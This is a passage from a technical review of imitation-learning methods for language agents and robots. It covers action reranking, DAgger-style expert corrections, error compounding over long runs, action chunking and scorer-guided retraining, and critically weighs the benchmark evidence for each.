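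Self-selection also helped a large model, the 550-billion-parameter Nemotron 3 Ultra, which went from 50.9% to 56.2% on Terminal-Bench 2.1 by choosing among its own actions. K2-Horizon gained about as much with stronger selectors, although it had fewer failures to prevent. Nemotron eliminated 11% of its failures, K2-Horizon 17% with four candidates, and TMAX-9B 36% with GPT-5.6 Sol. The stronger selector's skill seems to explain most of the largest gain, but not all of the smaller ones.

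*LLM-as-a-Verifier* (Kwok, Li and colleagues, 2026) offers some further evidence. Its method needs no training and is designed to avoid ties by using the probability-weighted average score instead of the most likely one. Suppose a scorer gives one candidate a 60% probability of a 4 and a 40% probability of a 5, and gives another 55% and 45%. The most likely score is 4 for both, but the averages are 4.40 and 4.45, so the second candidate wins.

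With nine candidates per step instead of one, Gemini 3 Flash's success on Terminal-Bench rose from 49.8% to 54.3%. On TauBench, which tests customer-service agents, Gemini 2.5 Flash rose from 48.7% to 55.7%. Most of the paper's experiments use Gemini 2.5 Flash as the scorer. If these two did as well, the TauBench gain came from a model choosing among its own candidates, and the Terminal-Bench gain came from an older model choosing for a newer one. That would be evidence against the idea that the gains come entirely from a stronger scorer's skill.

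Kwok and colleagues' headline result, 86.5% on Terminal-Bench, comes from choosing among finished runs. Gemini 2.5 Flash chose among five GPT-5.5 runs, which solved 83.1% of the tasks on average. A weaker model did help a stronger one here, but the gain was about three tasks. Finished runs are also easier to judge than single steps.

### Later steps and longer runs

Kang and colleagues also measured how often their trained scorer picked the same candidate as GPT-5.6 Sol. Agreement fell from 68% in the first four turns to 54% in turns 17 to 32. This drop is consistent with scorers getting worse as runs drift, but later decisions may also be harder for any scorer. The test used states from TMAX-9B's ordinary runs, so it doesn't show how the scorer performs in states that reranking produces.

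Reranking still helped in long runs. Kang and colleagues grouped the tasks by how many commands the agent used without reranking. In the longest group (25 to 64 commands for the two smaller models and 19 to 64 for the largest), the trained scorers added 11 points for the 4-billion-parameter model, 5 for TMAX-9B and 14 for the 27-billion-parameter model. Nearly all of the largest model's gain came from this group, but TMAX-9B gained most on medium-length tasks.

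These groups are based on how long the agent took, so a task that needed few steps counts as long if the agent got stuck in a loop. The results therefore fit the evidence that reranking helps agents that get stuck, but don't show that it helps more on tasks that need many steps. Bad luck in the baseline runs could also make them both longer and less successful, which would exaggerate the gain in the longest group.

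In one of Kang and colleagues' examples, self-selection helped an agent recover without a stronger model. The task was to repair a web application without changing its tests. At step 28 a test failed because of a configuration problem, and only one of the eight candidates applied the right fix. The 27-billion-parameter model picked that candidate from its own proposals, although part of its explanation was wrong. All the tests then passed. The model failed the task in all three runs without reranking and solved it in all three with reranking.

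## Training software agents on the states they reach themselves

An agent that relies on a strong selector such as Kimi-K3 needs it in every run, whereas DAgger needs the stronger model only during training and can teach the agent actions it would never have proposed. Two research groups have adapted DAgger to coding agents, and both measured how far an agent departs from the expert.

### An expert takes over partway through

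In *Imitation Learning for Multi-Turn LM Agents via On-Policy Expert Corrections*, Lauffer, Deng and colleagues (2025) collect training runs using a student, which is the policy being trained, and an expert, which is a stronger model.

1. The student starts to fix a bug.
2. At a turn drawn at random between 0 and 30, the expert takes over and finishes the run. It receives the whole history, with no hint that another model produced it.
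3. Keep the run only if the final patch passes the tests and the run contains no long repetitive stretch.
4. Train the student on the expert's actions. The student's own turns stay in the history, but a mask excludes them from the training targets.

In one published example, the bug was in how the program yamllint handled lists of files to ignore. The student read small chunks of the same three files, 27 reads in a row, without finding the cause. The expert then read two more chunks, identified the faulty code, reproduced the bug with a script and fixed it. A run like this includes a state that the expert's own runs would rarely reach and the steps to recover from it.

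In DAgger the expert labels every state, but here it takes over and finishes the run, so the tests can be used to check whether its actions worked. After it takes over, however, the expert's actions determine which states come next, so DAgger's guarantee no longer applies.

The main student was Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, which had already learned from 2,000 runs of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Claude was also the expert, and the training problems came from a set for which its own runs were available. The student succeeded in 36% of its attempts alone, while runs in which the expert took over succeeded 62.3% of the time. The expert could therefore repair many of the student's mistakes.

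### How far cloned students drift

To measure drift, Lauffer and colleagues took 10 problems and collected 50 runs from each model. They compared Claude with two students, of 7 and 32 billion parameters, that had learned from Claude's runs by behaviour cloning. At each turn, an embedding model converted the whole history so far into 4,096 numbers, with similar histories getting similar numbers. They fitted Gaussian distributions to groups of ten runs and calculated the Fréchet distance d between student and expert:

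d² = |μ₁ − μ₂|² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½)

μ is a group's average and Σ is its covariance, which describes how the runs spread around that average. If each history were a single number, d² would be the squared difference between the averages plus the squared difference between the standard deviations. For a student with an average of 2 and a standard deviation of 1.5, and an expert with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, d² would be 4.25.

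Both students had learned to imitate the expert, but their distance from it fell slightly until about turn 10, rose sharply until turn 30, and then kept growing steadily.

Ten runs are too few to estimate a spread in 4,096 dimensions well. But the distance between two groups of expert runs, calculated the same way, stayed very low, so the small groups don't explain the growth. Harmless differences in wording might explain some of the growth, because they accumulate in the history. Later turns also include only the runs that haven't finished. If the student's longest runs are mostly stuck ones, the distance will rise even if its typical run stays close to the expert.

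This is good evidence that cloned coding agents drift. Lauffer and colleagues never repeated the measurement on a student trained with corrections, so it doesn't show that corrections reduce the drift.

### What the corrected runs added

The table shows how many SWE-bench Verified problems the 32B student solved after further training on different mixtures of runs.

| Further training | Total runs | Solved |
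|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 31.2% |
| Expert runs only | 2,000 | 34.4% |
| Expert runs only | 3,000 | 36.0% |
| 961 corrected and 961 expert runs | 1,922 | 39.0% |
| 961 corrected and 2,000 expert runs | 2,961 | 40.0% |

Including corrections added 4.6 points in the smaller comparison and 4 in the larger one, for about the same number of runs. With 500 problems, the margin of error on gaps like these is up to about 6 points, so neither gap is conclusive alone. Early experiments also suggested that mixing the two kinds of run works better than using either alone.

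Without masking, the 32B student also trained on its own turns from the corrected runs and solved only 31.8%, losing almost all of the gain. Training on complete runs of its own made it much worse, even though Lauffer and colleagues kept only the successful ones. Training on the states the student reaches is therefore not enough if it learns to imitate its own actions there. Masking made no difference for the 7B student, whose expert was a cloned 32B model.

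The filter for repetitive runs mattered almost as much. It removes a run if the agent repeats an identical action three times in a row or reads files 20 or more times in a row. It removed only 3.6% of the 32B student's corrected runs, but without it the student solved 36.4% of problems instead of 40.0%. On SWE-bench Lite, a different set of problems, leaving out the filter lowered the 7B student's score from 17% to 11%, below its 13.3% before training.

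Passing the tests doesn't guarantee a good example. But the filter, as described, would also remove the yamllint run, in which the expert rescued the student from a loop. The filtered training data contains few such rescues. The expert in that run also began with two more reads like the student's, and without the filter those reads become training targets.

This may help explain why corrections did so little to reduce looping. Lauffer and colleagues had GPT-5 classify the failed runs by their last 20 turns. Among failures without a submitted patch, the share stuck in a loop was 58.0% before further training, 50.0% after training on 3,000 expert runs, and 53.7% after training on the best mixture with corrections. These percentages imply about 40, 28 and 29 looping runs. Further training reduced looping, but ordinary expert runs worked just as well as corrections.

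The model trained on the best mixture solved 20 more problems than the one trained on 3,000 expert runs. About 18 of these came from fewer wrong patches and two from fewer runs that ended without a patch. In K2-Horizon, by contrast, reranking rescued runs that had got stuck but didn't change the rate of wrong submissions. The two methods may fix different failures, but the models and tasks differ too much for a firm conclusion.

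If drift grows with each turn, corrections from later turns should help more. Students trained on takeovers at turns 0 to 6, 7 to 15 and 16 to 30 solved 31.0%, 32.4% and 32.6% of problems, respectively. The results are in the expected order, but the highest and lowest differ by only eight problems, and none of these smaller training sets improved much on the original 31.2%.

### Expert labels at every turn

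*Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* stays closer to the original DAgger algorithm. Li and colleagues let the expert and student alternate at random within each run. The expert writes the action it would take in every state, even when the student is acting, and the student trains on the expert's actions. Their method updates the student on each new batch, whereas the original retrains it on everything collected so far.

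They compared this with *on-policy distillation*, in which the student writes all the actions and the expert assigns a probability to each token the student wrote. Training makes a token more likely if the expert gave it a higher probability than the student did, and less likely if the expert gave it a lower one. This provides feedback on every token, but little information about a good action that the student never writes. Reranking has much the same difficulty in a blind spot, while a DAgger label shows the student the missing action.

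The students were Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, and the expert was a Qwen3 coding model with 30 billion. The table shows success on the 466 SWE-bench Verified problems that worked in the researchers' setup.

| Training | 4B student | 8B student |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.2% | 7.7% |
| Reinforcement learning on test results | 11.6% | 8.2% |
| Behaviour cloning | 22.9% | 23.4% |
| On-policy distillation | 23.4% | 26.2% |
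| Student starts, expert finishes | 24.5% | 27.3% |
| DAgger, alternating turns | 27.3% | 29.8% |

The margin of error on a difference between two methods is again up to about 6 points. DAgger's leads over cloning, 4.4 points for the smaller student and 6.4 for the larger, are together fairly convincing. Its leads over on-policy distillation and over the version where the expert finishes the run are less certain, although DAgger scored higher than both with each student.

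Alternating turns gives the student very little training in the states it reaches after a long time on its own, a drawback that isn't visible in the success rates. The expert took every turn in the first of five rounds, 80% in the second and 60% in the last three. Even in those last rounds, the student had only a 1% chance of taking any given five turns in a row, so a loop of 27 reads like the one in the yamllint run would practically never occur. The student therefore learns to correct small deviations soon after they happen.

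The failure analysis here covers too few runs to show whether loops, a useful sign of drift, became less common. Among runs that failed without submitting a patch, loops made up 30.5% after cloning, 44.3% after on-policy distillation and 22.7% after DAgger. But students trained with any of the three methods submitted a patch in about 98% of runs, so each percentage describes only two or three runs.

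### Divergence from the expert

Li and colleagues also measured how much the student and expert disagree in states the student reaches. They ran the 4B student once on each of 100 problems and calculated the average reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence, or reverse KL, over the tokens. For a single token it is

KL = Σ p(x) · ln(p(x)/q(x))

where p(x) is the student's probability for a possible token x and q(x) is the expert's. It is 0 if they agree exactly. With two possible tokens, a student that gives the first a probability of 0.8 has a divergence of 0.09 from an expert that gives it 0.6, and 0.13 from one that gives it 0.56.

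The divergence started at about 0.27. Cloning first reduced it to 0.10, but it rose to about 0.126 as training continued. With DAgger, it fell to about 0.10 and stayed there. This is the most direct evidence so far that corrections work as the theory predicts, because the bound uTe depends on the policy's error rate in the states it reaches itself.

Disagreement rose from 0.10 to 0.126 during training, not during a run, and the figure is an average over all turns. This weakens the conclusion, because the average doesn't show whether disagreement grows from early to late turns, as it would if mistakes led to more mistakes.

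Cloning also used much less data. For cloning, Li and colleagues kept only the 684 expert runs that passed the tests, whereas for DAgger they collected up to 2,560 runs and required only a valid submission. More training on so few runs may have caused overfitting, which could by itself raise the divergence.

A comparison with far more demonstrations suggests that corrections help even when expert runs are plentiful. In *A Few Teacher Steps Go a Long Way* (2026), an expert took over from an 8-billion-parameter student for three turns on 760 terminal tasks. On 70 test tasks, the resulting student scored 5.4 percentage points higher (95% interval 0.4 to 10.4) than the best student cloned from up to 15,209 full demonstrations. Using the expert to collect its data also cost 83% less.

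*On-Policy Distillation with Curriculum Turn-level Guidance for Multi-turn Agents* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) measured the expert's perplexity on what the student wrote at each turn. A perplexity of 4 means the expert gave the student's tokens a typical probability of one in four. In household, science and shopping tasks, perplexity rose from turn to turn under ordinary on-policy distillation and remained high after 200 training steps.

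Li, Zheng and colleagues then mixed expert turns into the student's runs, starting with only expert turns and phasing them out over the first 80% of training. Perplexity fell at every turn, and most at later ones. Averaged across students of three sizes, the success rate was 25.5% higher in relative terms than with ordinary on-policy distillation. The lower perplexity may mean that the student drifts less over a run, but expert turns that remain in the history also keep the run close to familiar states, whether or not the student has improved. Measuring perplexity in runs where the student acts alone would separate the two effects.

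Rising perplexity is also a problem for training, because the expert may give poor advice in unfamiliar states. *SAGE-OPD* (2026) therefore proposes choosing which turns use the expert's feedback and how much weight to give it.

A low divergence can be misleading for a related reason. In *State-OPD* (2026), the sampled reverse KL declined at later turns when the expert's context included the student's earlier reasoning. Removing that reasoning while keeping the student's responses the same reversed the decline. The reasoning seems to have pulled the expert's predictions toward the student's, much as failed attempts influenced the models that Cheng and colleagues tested. Disagreement with the expert is therefore a better measure of drift when the expert's context leaves out the student's reasoning.

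### Can an expert judge one step at a time?

Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Student-Centered Distillation Narrows the Agentic Gap Between Small and Large LLMs* that DAgger is a poor fit for language agents. DAgger requires an expert label at every step. An expert driver can see at once that a car is heading for the ditch, but many of an agent's actions prove right or wrong only later, through a tool's output or the final result. DAgger also treats every label as correct, although a language model serving as the expert makes mistakes.

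Their method, SCoRe, corrects runs with hindsight.

1. The student attempts the whole task.
2. If its answer is wrong, the expert reads the run and the correct answer, finds the earliest error and rewrites that step.
3. The student continues from the corrected step. If it fails again, the expert corrects another step, for up to five attempts.
4. If the student succeeds, keep the run for training.

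A second phase uses reinforcement learning. The student restarts from just before its original error and earns a reward for solving the task, or a smaller one for reproducing the expert's correction.

On eight sets of mathematics and factual questions, a 7-billion-parameter student averaged 43.0 after cloning, 46.1 after training on corrected runs, and 52.3 after reinforcement learning. Its 72-billion-parameter expert averaged 51.1. Much of the gain therefore came from the student's own exploration. In a separate web research test, an 8-billion-parameter student scored 22.8 after cloning, 24.2 after on-policy distillation, and 25.4 after training on corrected runs. Reinforcement learning raised that last score to 30.5.

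Lyu and colleagues also prove that the student's extra loss grows linearly with the horizon instead of quadratically. As they acknowledge, this result is conditional on the student having a low error rate in the states it reaches itself, which the training is supposed to achieve. Their runs had at most eight steps, so the experiments hardly test how errors accumulate.

An expert that sees the answer key can make corrections the student could not have anticipated. One training question was which award the performer of "Smoke on the Water" earned. The student found that members of Deep Purple had won an Ivor Novello Award and gave that answer. The answer key listed "Rock and Roll Hall of Fame", so the expert replaced the step with a search for the band's induction. Nothing in the student's history made this the better answer. The student was then marked as successful, which counted as confirmation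 that the correction was sound.

The DAgger results partly answer the objection. Li and colleagues used labels from every turn, without hindsight and without checking whether the runs passed the tests. Their students still did better than students trained by behavior cloning, in runs of up to 100 turns. Step-by-step labels can evidently work for coding agents, at least when the expert takes most of the turns and the states stay fairly familiar to it.

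Experiments on the length of a correction give some support to both sides. *A Few Teacher Steps Go a Long Way* compares single expert turns with short expert continuations, each starting from a random point in a student's run. Three turns beat one by 7.8 points on the terminal tasks (95% interval 0.6 to 15.0) and by 0.5 points, also a clear difference, on multi-step questions answered by searching Wikipedia. A single action may be too short to show how to recover from a mistake. That also counts against replacing a single step as SCoRe does, although SCoRe picks the step with hindsight.

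The same experiments give little support to the claim that filtering out the expert's errors is crucial. Discarding continuations that ended in failure lowered accuracy by 0.25 points on the Wikipedia questions and raised it by 1.2 points on household tasks, and both intervals included zero. Very long continuations could even do harm. On the Wikipedia questions, when the expert had taken over only from failed runs, dropping everything after its third turn raised accuracy by 0.3 points, perhaps because the expert was also performing poorly by then.

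*Teacher-Student Gaps Are Not Enough* (2026) points out that even a correct expert action can be wrong for the student, because its value depends on whether the student can finish the task from the resulting state. For example, an expert might begin a large code rewrite that it could complete easily but the student would botch. The paper proposes emphasising an expert's action in training only if taking it improves the student's final result.

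### What corrections cost

All these methods need an expert that is better than the student at the task. This is easy for a small model but not for the strongest one available, whose developers would have to use human experts or give the model extra help. Training also requires access to the student's weights or a fine-tuning service. Zainullina and colleagues needed neither to rerank GPT-4o's actions. On-policy distillation also requires the expert's token probabilities, which many companies don't provide, while DAgger needs only the text of the expert's actions.

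Training on corrections can require many expert queries. In Li and colleagues' experiments, student runs usually ended within about 40 turns. At 40 turns per run, labelling all 2,560 runs would take about 100,000 expert actions. A reranked agent that calls a strong selector once per step would make as many calls in its first 2,560 runs of that length, and would need more for every later run. Corrections therefore make more sense for an agent that will do many similar tasks, while reranking makes more sense for one that will do few or whose base model changes often.

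Developers can reduce the number of queries by having the expert take over only from runs in which the student failed. *A Few Teacher Steps Go a Long Way* reports that this cuts the expert's cost by 30% on the Wikipedia questions and 42% on the household tasks. Shorter continuations give accuracy close to that of full, unfiltered ones on both. SCoRe also uses few tokens, about 800 per correction for a mathematics problem and 1,300 for a search task.

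Short corrections also compared well with other kinds of training on the student's own runs. On unfamiliar household tasks, training on three-turn continuations raised a student's success rate from 71.5% to 77.2% and took 0.67 hours on an H100 processor. On-policy distillation never exceeded 72.9%, even after 9.9 hours. On the Wikipedia questions, reinforcement learning needed about four to six times as much computing to match a student trained on one-turn corrections, with the expert's fees converted into computing time.

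### No direct test against reranking

A limited search found no study that compares reranking and expert corrections on the same language agent with equal compute. On SWE-bench Verified, Zainullina and colleagues' reranking and Lauffer and colleagues' further training each added about nine points. These gains are hard to compare because the two groups used different base models, agent software and numbers of test problems, and one allowed restarts. Training on ordinary expert runs would also have produced about five of the nine points from further training.

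In Choudhury's household experiment, reranking did almost as well as giving the same agent another round of training. But that training used rewards instead of an expert's corrections, and the two options didn't have equal budgets.

A fair test could give two copies of one agent the same expert and token budget. The expert would choose among one copy's candidate actions at each step and write corrections to train the other. The budget would have to include later use, since only the reranked copy would still need the expert. Lauffer and colleagues' embedding method could measure how far each copy drifts from the expert by turn 10, 30 or 50, and it would work for a reranked agent without modification.

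The two approaches could also be combined. Lauffer and colleagues suggest that a model given more computation, for instance to choose the best of several samples, could supply the corrections in place of a stronger model. A student could then learn from its own reranked actions in the states where it usually fails. This would remove the need for a separate expert, but the corrections would still be limited to actions the student can propose.

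## Expert corrections on robots, from people and from scorers

Correcting a robot usually requires a person to watch it work and take over the controls when it goes wrong. That person could instead spend the time recording more demonstrations. The better choice depends partly on how much damage a single mistake does.

### When a mistake can be repaired

In DAgger's bound uTe, u is the largest loss that one mistake can cause if the expert then takes over. It is called the task's *recoverability*. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) defines it as the largest gap, over all states s and actions a, between Q(s, expert's action) and Q(s, a), where Q is the action-value when the expert makes every later decision. Despite the name, a small u means that the expert can recover easily.

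According to *How to Guide Your Learner* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2023), the number of expert runs needed for a given accuracy in a task with S possible states grows as S·T² for behaviour cloning and as u·S·T for DAgger. With T = 100 and u = 3, cloning would need about 33 times as many runs, ignoring constant factors. But u is small only if no possible wrong action does much harm, a condition Liu and colleagues consider unrealistic in risky settings.

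This explains how DAgger can have a better guarantee than cloning even though Rajaraman and colleagues proved that it has no advantage in their worst case, a task without recovery. Rajaraman, Han and colleagues (2021) explain that case informally in *Provably Breaking the Quadratic Error Compounding Barrier in Imitation Learning, Optimally*. In a task with S states, after n expert runs, the learner has a chance of about S/n at each step of being in a state where it never saw the expert act. By step t, the chance that it has already made a mistake is about S·t/n, and after a mistake it loses one point per step. Over a run of T steps, the expected loss is about S·T²/(2n). With 10 states, 10,000 expert runs and T = 100, that is 5 points.

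Questioning the expert doesn't help in this task, because the learner's own practice runs also miss some of the rare states. The learner does better if it knows in advance how actions change the state, because it can then plan a way back, as a driver who has left the road steers towards it. Rajaraman, Han and colleagues prove that with this knowledge the loss grows as T^1.5 instead of T².

Liu and colleagues also propose that the expert step in whenever the learner's action would add more than a threshold p to the total loss. If this happens in a fraction f of steps, the total loss is at most pT + f·eT², where e is the learner's error rate on the data collected this way. With e = 0.001, T = 100, p = 0.002 and f = 0.05, the bound is 0.2 + 0.5 = 0.7, compared with 10 for cloning at the same error rate. The rule requires an estimate of how much loss each action would add, which a good scorer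 could provide.

### Why long runs can be safe to clone

Foster and colleagues prove that cloning can avoid quadratic growth without any corrections, under four conditions.

1. Training uses *log loss*, which penalises the policy by −ln(p) when it gave the expert's action a probability of p. A probability of 0.99 costs 0.01, and a probability of 0.01 costs 4.6.
2. The policies that training can produce include one identical to the expert.
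3. The complexity of the policy doesn't grow with the length of the task. This usually requires the same network to make the decisions at every step.
4. The total reward for a run stays within a fixed range, R. If a run earns 1 for success and 0 for failure, R is 1.

Suppose the expert is deterministic, there are n recorded runs, and training chooses among M possible policies. With 95% probability, the cloned policy's average reward is within 8R·ln(40M)/n of the expert's. For a million possible policies and a pass/fail task, about 1,400 runs are enough to bring the success rate within 10 percentage points of the expert's with that probability, whether the task takes 10 steps or 10,000.

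The proof counts runs in which the learner and a deterministic expert disagree, rather than individual steps. The two follow the same path until they first disagree, so the share of runs with a disagreement is the same whichever of them is acting. Training with log loss keeps that share low at any run length, partly because longer runs also contain more evidence about how the expert behaves, though a mistake may still ruin the rest of its run.

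The quadratic argument instead fixes the error rate per step, so longer runs are more likely to contain a mistake. Foster and colleagues show that this rate can change as tasks get longer.

On a pass/fail task, DAgger's usual guarantee is better than log-loss cloning's only if no single mistake lowers the expert's chance of success by more than about 1/T. Foster and colleagues also prove that no interactive method can beat log-loss cloning for every class of policies, even when mistakes are easy to repair. DAgger can still do better if the policy uses separate parameters for each step, but almost all practical systems share parameters across steps.

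In their experiments, the gap between learner and expert didn't grow with the horizon in an Atari game or with a simulated walking figure. It did grow when the task was to close a sequence of brackets, where longer sequences required a more complex policy. In every experiment the learner had the same network architecture as the expert, so the second condition held by design. That condition rarely holds when a robot copies a person or a small language model copies a much larger one, so the drift that Lauffer and colleagues measured in cloned coding agents is compatible with the proof.

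Foster and colleagues still expect corrections to help in practice, for reasons that may have nothing to do with the horizon. The policy may be unable to represent the expert, in which case errors can again grow with T. The expert may also do something complicated that doesn't matter. For example, a person might pick up a mug in many different ways, depending on habits that are hard to predict. A robot trained by cloning has to learn all of them, while one trained with corrections can pick up the mug in its own way and learn only what to do next. Foster and colleagues construct a two-step task like this, where DAgger needs very few runs and cloning needs arbitrarily many. Errors can hardly accumulate over two steps, so an improvement from corrections doesn't show that the robot had been drifting.

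### Small errors in continuous movement

The guarantee for log loss is little use for many robots. If the expert moves the gripper 10.0 millimetres and the policy moves it 10.1, that counts as a disagreement. A policy with continuous movements never matches a deterministic expert exactly, so every run contains a disagreement.

Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) prove in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* that such small errors can grow exponentially with the number of steps. For example, if each step multiplied a deviation by 1.1, an error of 0.1 millimetres would reach about 12 millimetres after 50 steps and 1.4 metres after 100.

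Their main result concerns systems that look easy to control because small disturbances die away whether or not the expert is steering. Even when the expert's actions are smooth and deterministic, a learner that has only recordings and produces a smooth, deterministic policy can have exponentially larger error when it acts alone than it has on the expert's states.

The proof uses two systems, each with its own expert. Each expert would destabilise the other's system, and the recordings don't contain enough information to tell which system the learner is in. Doing nothing would be safe in both, but would imitate the expert poorly. Any smooth, deterministic policy that imitates the expert well makes one of the two systems unstable.

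This result does not apply to all learners. Even simple cloning works if the demonstrations cover a wide enough range of states. Policies can also avoid the problem if they commit to several actions at a time, or if their randomness varies from state to state. Diffusion policies, which generate actions by gradually removing noise, have this kind of randomness. In a simulation of one of the difficult systems, a diffusion policy strayed less than ordinary cloning, and less still when it executed four or eight actions at a time. But leaving the controls at zero eventually worked better than any of the learned policies.

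Simchowitz and colleagues prove that if a system is unstable by itself, no method that learns only from recordings can rule out exponential error growth. The proof doesn't cover corrections, so in theory they have more room to help on robots than in tasks with discrete actions. However, the proof is about worst cases. The simulated walker in Foster and colleagues' experiments also had continuous actions, and its errors didn't grow with the horizon.

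### What corrections reveal about action chunks

Executing a whole action chunk before looking at a new camera image makes a robot slower to react, but it often raises the success rate. A common explanation is that fewer decisions leave fewer opportunities for errors to accumulate. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) supports this explanation with theory and experiments.

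Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics*, tested that explanation against another: people remember what they have just done, while most robot policies receive only the latest one or two images. Suppose a person always pauses for ten steps before inserting a part. In the recordings, the paused scene is followed nine times by more waiting and once by the insertion. A policy that receives only the current image has no record of how long it has been waiting. If it copies these proportions exactly, it will still be waiting after 20 steps in about 12% of cases. If it always picks the most common action, it will wait forever. Executing 15 movements at a time carries it through the pause.

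Most of the evidence comes from a simulated task in which a robot picks up a table leg and screws it into a table top. Zeng and colleagues used demonstrations from a person and from two scripted experts. One script chose its actions from the current and previous images only, the same information the standard policy receives. The other included pauses, repeated alignment movements and other behaviour that depended on hidden memory. The policies always predicted 15 movements at a time, and Zeng and colleagues varied how many the robot executed before the policy predicted again.

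| Demonstrations | Images the policy sees | Best number of movements to execute |
|---|---|---|
| 200 from a person | 2 | 6 |
| 200 from a person | 16 or 20 | 1 or 2 |
| 200 from the script without memory | 2 | 1 |
| 100 from the script without memory | 2 | 4 |
| 1,000 from the script with memory | 2 | 6 |
| 1,000 from the script with memory | 12 to 20 | Fewer than 4 |

When the expert used no hidden memory, or the policy could see far enough back, executing long sequences no longer helped. Three other simulated tasks showed the same pattern. The fourth row is an exception. With only 100 demonstrations, the policy benefited from executing four movements at a time even though the expert had no hidden memory, which suggests that errors did accumulate when training data was scarce.

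Zeng and colleagues then used corrections to test the role of accumulated errors more directly. If long sequences help mainly by limiting drift, they should lose much of their advantage once the policy is trained on the states it reaches. The researchers chose *HG-DAgger* (human-gated DAgger), in which a person watches the robot and takes over when necessary. In ordinary DAgger, a person has to label every state while the robot may be in control, and Liu and colleagues note that people give worse labels when they can't feel the effect of their own actions.

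The version in this experiment was partly automatic.

1. Run the policy until it has failed 50 times.
2. Have a person mark the moment in each failed run when the robot first went wrong.
3. Reset the simulator to that moment and let the scripted expert finish the task.
4. Add 40 successful corrections to the training data, retrain the policy, and repeat for three rounds.

They did this separately for five sequence lengths and both scripted experts, so one person had to mark 1,500 failures. The corrections shifted the advantage slightly towards shorter sequences for the expert without memory, but not noticeably for the expert with memory.

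The corrections reduced some failures, such as missing the hole or failing to screw in the leg. But policies that learned from the expert with memory still hovered over the leg or kept realigning it. In these loops the robot is in familiar states, where its training data supports both continuing and stopping. More examples from the same expert don't resolve that ambiguity and may reinforce it.

Zeng and colleagues conclude that accumulated errors matter, but much less than the expert's hidden memory. The evidence is good on the table task with at least 200 demonstrations. It is weaker for the many robot projects that use only 50 to 100, where the paper's results suggest that errors accumulate more. They also tested corrections on only one task, starting from 200 demonstrations, when more data no longer changed the best sequence length much.

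Zeng and colleagues also tried a remedy that Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues had proposed. It adds small random disturbances to the expert's movements during recording but stores the movements the expert intended, so the recordings show how to recover from small deviations before the learner makes any. Some amounts of noise raised the success rate, but again the advantage didn't clearly shift towards shorter sequences. Zeng and colleagues don't consider this a clean test, because the noise can also make the expert's intentions harder to infer.

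On two real tasks, giving the policy more images had a much larger effect. The robot had to tip a single pill out of a bottle in one task and slide a slip of paper into a small bag in the other. When it executed two movements at a time, going from two images to eight raised success from 22 of 40 trials to 35. Policies with two images did best when they executed eight movements at a time, succeeding in 31 of 40 trials. The difference between 31 and 35 could be chance, so it is less certain that using more images is better than executing more movements at a time.

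These results also suggest that reranking may have made up for missing memory instead of preventing drift in Yang and colleagues' experiment. Their robot switched back and forth between two ways of grasping a pen, and their scorer largely eliminated the switching. Zeng and colleagues saw similar switching in policies that had no memory of which plan they had started. A policy given more images, or a scorer that is given previous decisions, like Hsieh and colleagues', would address missing memory more directly.

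### A scorer in place of the supervisor

*Visual Verification Enables Inference-time Steering and Autonomous Policy Improvement* (2026) describes VERITAS, a method that replaces the supervisor with a scorer and uses reranking to collect training data as follows.

1. At the start of a run, a vision-language model identifies the relevant objects and draws a path for the gripper on the camera image.
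2. At each decision, the policy proposes several action chunks. The scorer works out where each would move the gripper in the image and picks the one closest to the path.
3. If the run succeeds, add it to the training data.
4. Use ordinary behaviour cloning to retrain the policy on the successful runs.

The real robot chose among five chunks at each decision. The vision-language model draws the path only once, so scoring takes less than a millisecond. The scorer needs no training for the task, and after step 4 the policy can act without it.

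The simulation experiments used a version of π0 as the base policy and four tasks from SIMPLER, including putting a carrot on a plate and stacking blocks. Reranking raised average success by 12.6 percentage points. Retraining the policy on 656 successful reranked runs raised average success by 9.7 points without reranking at test time. Retraining therefore preserved about three quarters of the gain, and the 3-point difference could be due to chance.

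Most of the improvement from retraining came from block stacking, where success rose from 31.3% to 59.2%. The other three tasks must have gained less than 4 percentage points on average. Reranking also helped most on block stacking, perhaps because the policy's proposals vary more when its uncertainty is high, which gives the scorer a wider range of options.

In the published bar charts, reranking raised average success on real robots from about 37% to 58%, a gain of about 21 points, although the text gives the average improvement as 35%. Each average covers 200 trials on four tasks, so the 95% interval for the gain is roughly 12 to 31 points. V-GPS, the scorer that lowered success in several of the earlier robot experiments, raised it by about 10 points here after training on data from this type of robot.

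The real-robot experiments also compared successful reranked runs with human demonstrations as training data. After retraining on 50 reranked runs, the robot put the carrot on the plate in 70% of trials, compared with 65% after training on 50 demonstrations. With 20 trials for each policy, the difference is one success, and the margin of error is almost 30 points. The two kinds of data may be equally useful, but there are too few trials to establish that, or to tell whether retraining did better than reranking alone, which succeeded in 58% of trials on the same task.

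It is unclear how much of the gain from retraining is due to the scorer. Training on any successful runs of these four tasks might have helped a general-purpose policy specialise in them. Retraining a second copy of the policy on an equal number of successful runs collected without reranking would test this, but the main experiments don't include that comparison. Successful runs don't always make useful training data, though. In Lauffer and colleagues' experiments, training a coding agent on its own successful runs made it much worse.

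According to the paper, this approach reduces drift because all the training data comes from states the robot reached itself. But unlike DAgger, VERITAS discards failed runs, so the states where the robot most needs help are the least likely to enter the training data. The runs it keeps contain only actions the policy proposed.

The scorer is also poorly suited to guiding recovery. Its path stays the same throughout the run, so if the gripper knocks the carrot aside, the path still leads to where the carrot used to be. Redrawing the path after each failed grasp would help, but would require more calls to the vision-language model. The experiments measured success rates, not recovery or distance from the training data, so they don't show whether the retrained policy drifts less.

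### Corrections and scores in one training loop

Physical Intelligence, the company behind π0, uses both human corrections and a learned scorer to train a later model, π∗0.6. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π∗0.6*, call the method RECAP. It starts from a policy already trained on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations, covering many tasks and several kinds of robot. The following steps can then be repeated for a particular task.

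1. Let the robot attempt the task and record whether each run succeeds. In some runs, a person takes over to correct mistakes, as in HG-DAgger.
2. Train a value model on all the data so far to predict how many steps remain until success.
3. Use its predictions to mark each action in the data as better or worse than expected.
4. Train the policy on all the data, with these marks as an additional input.

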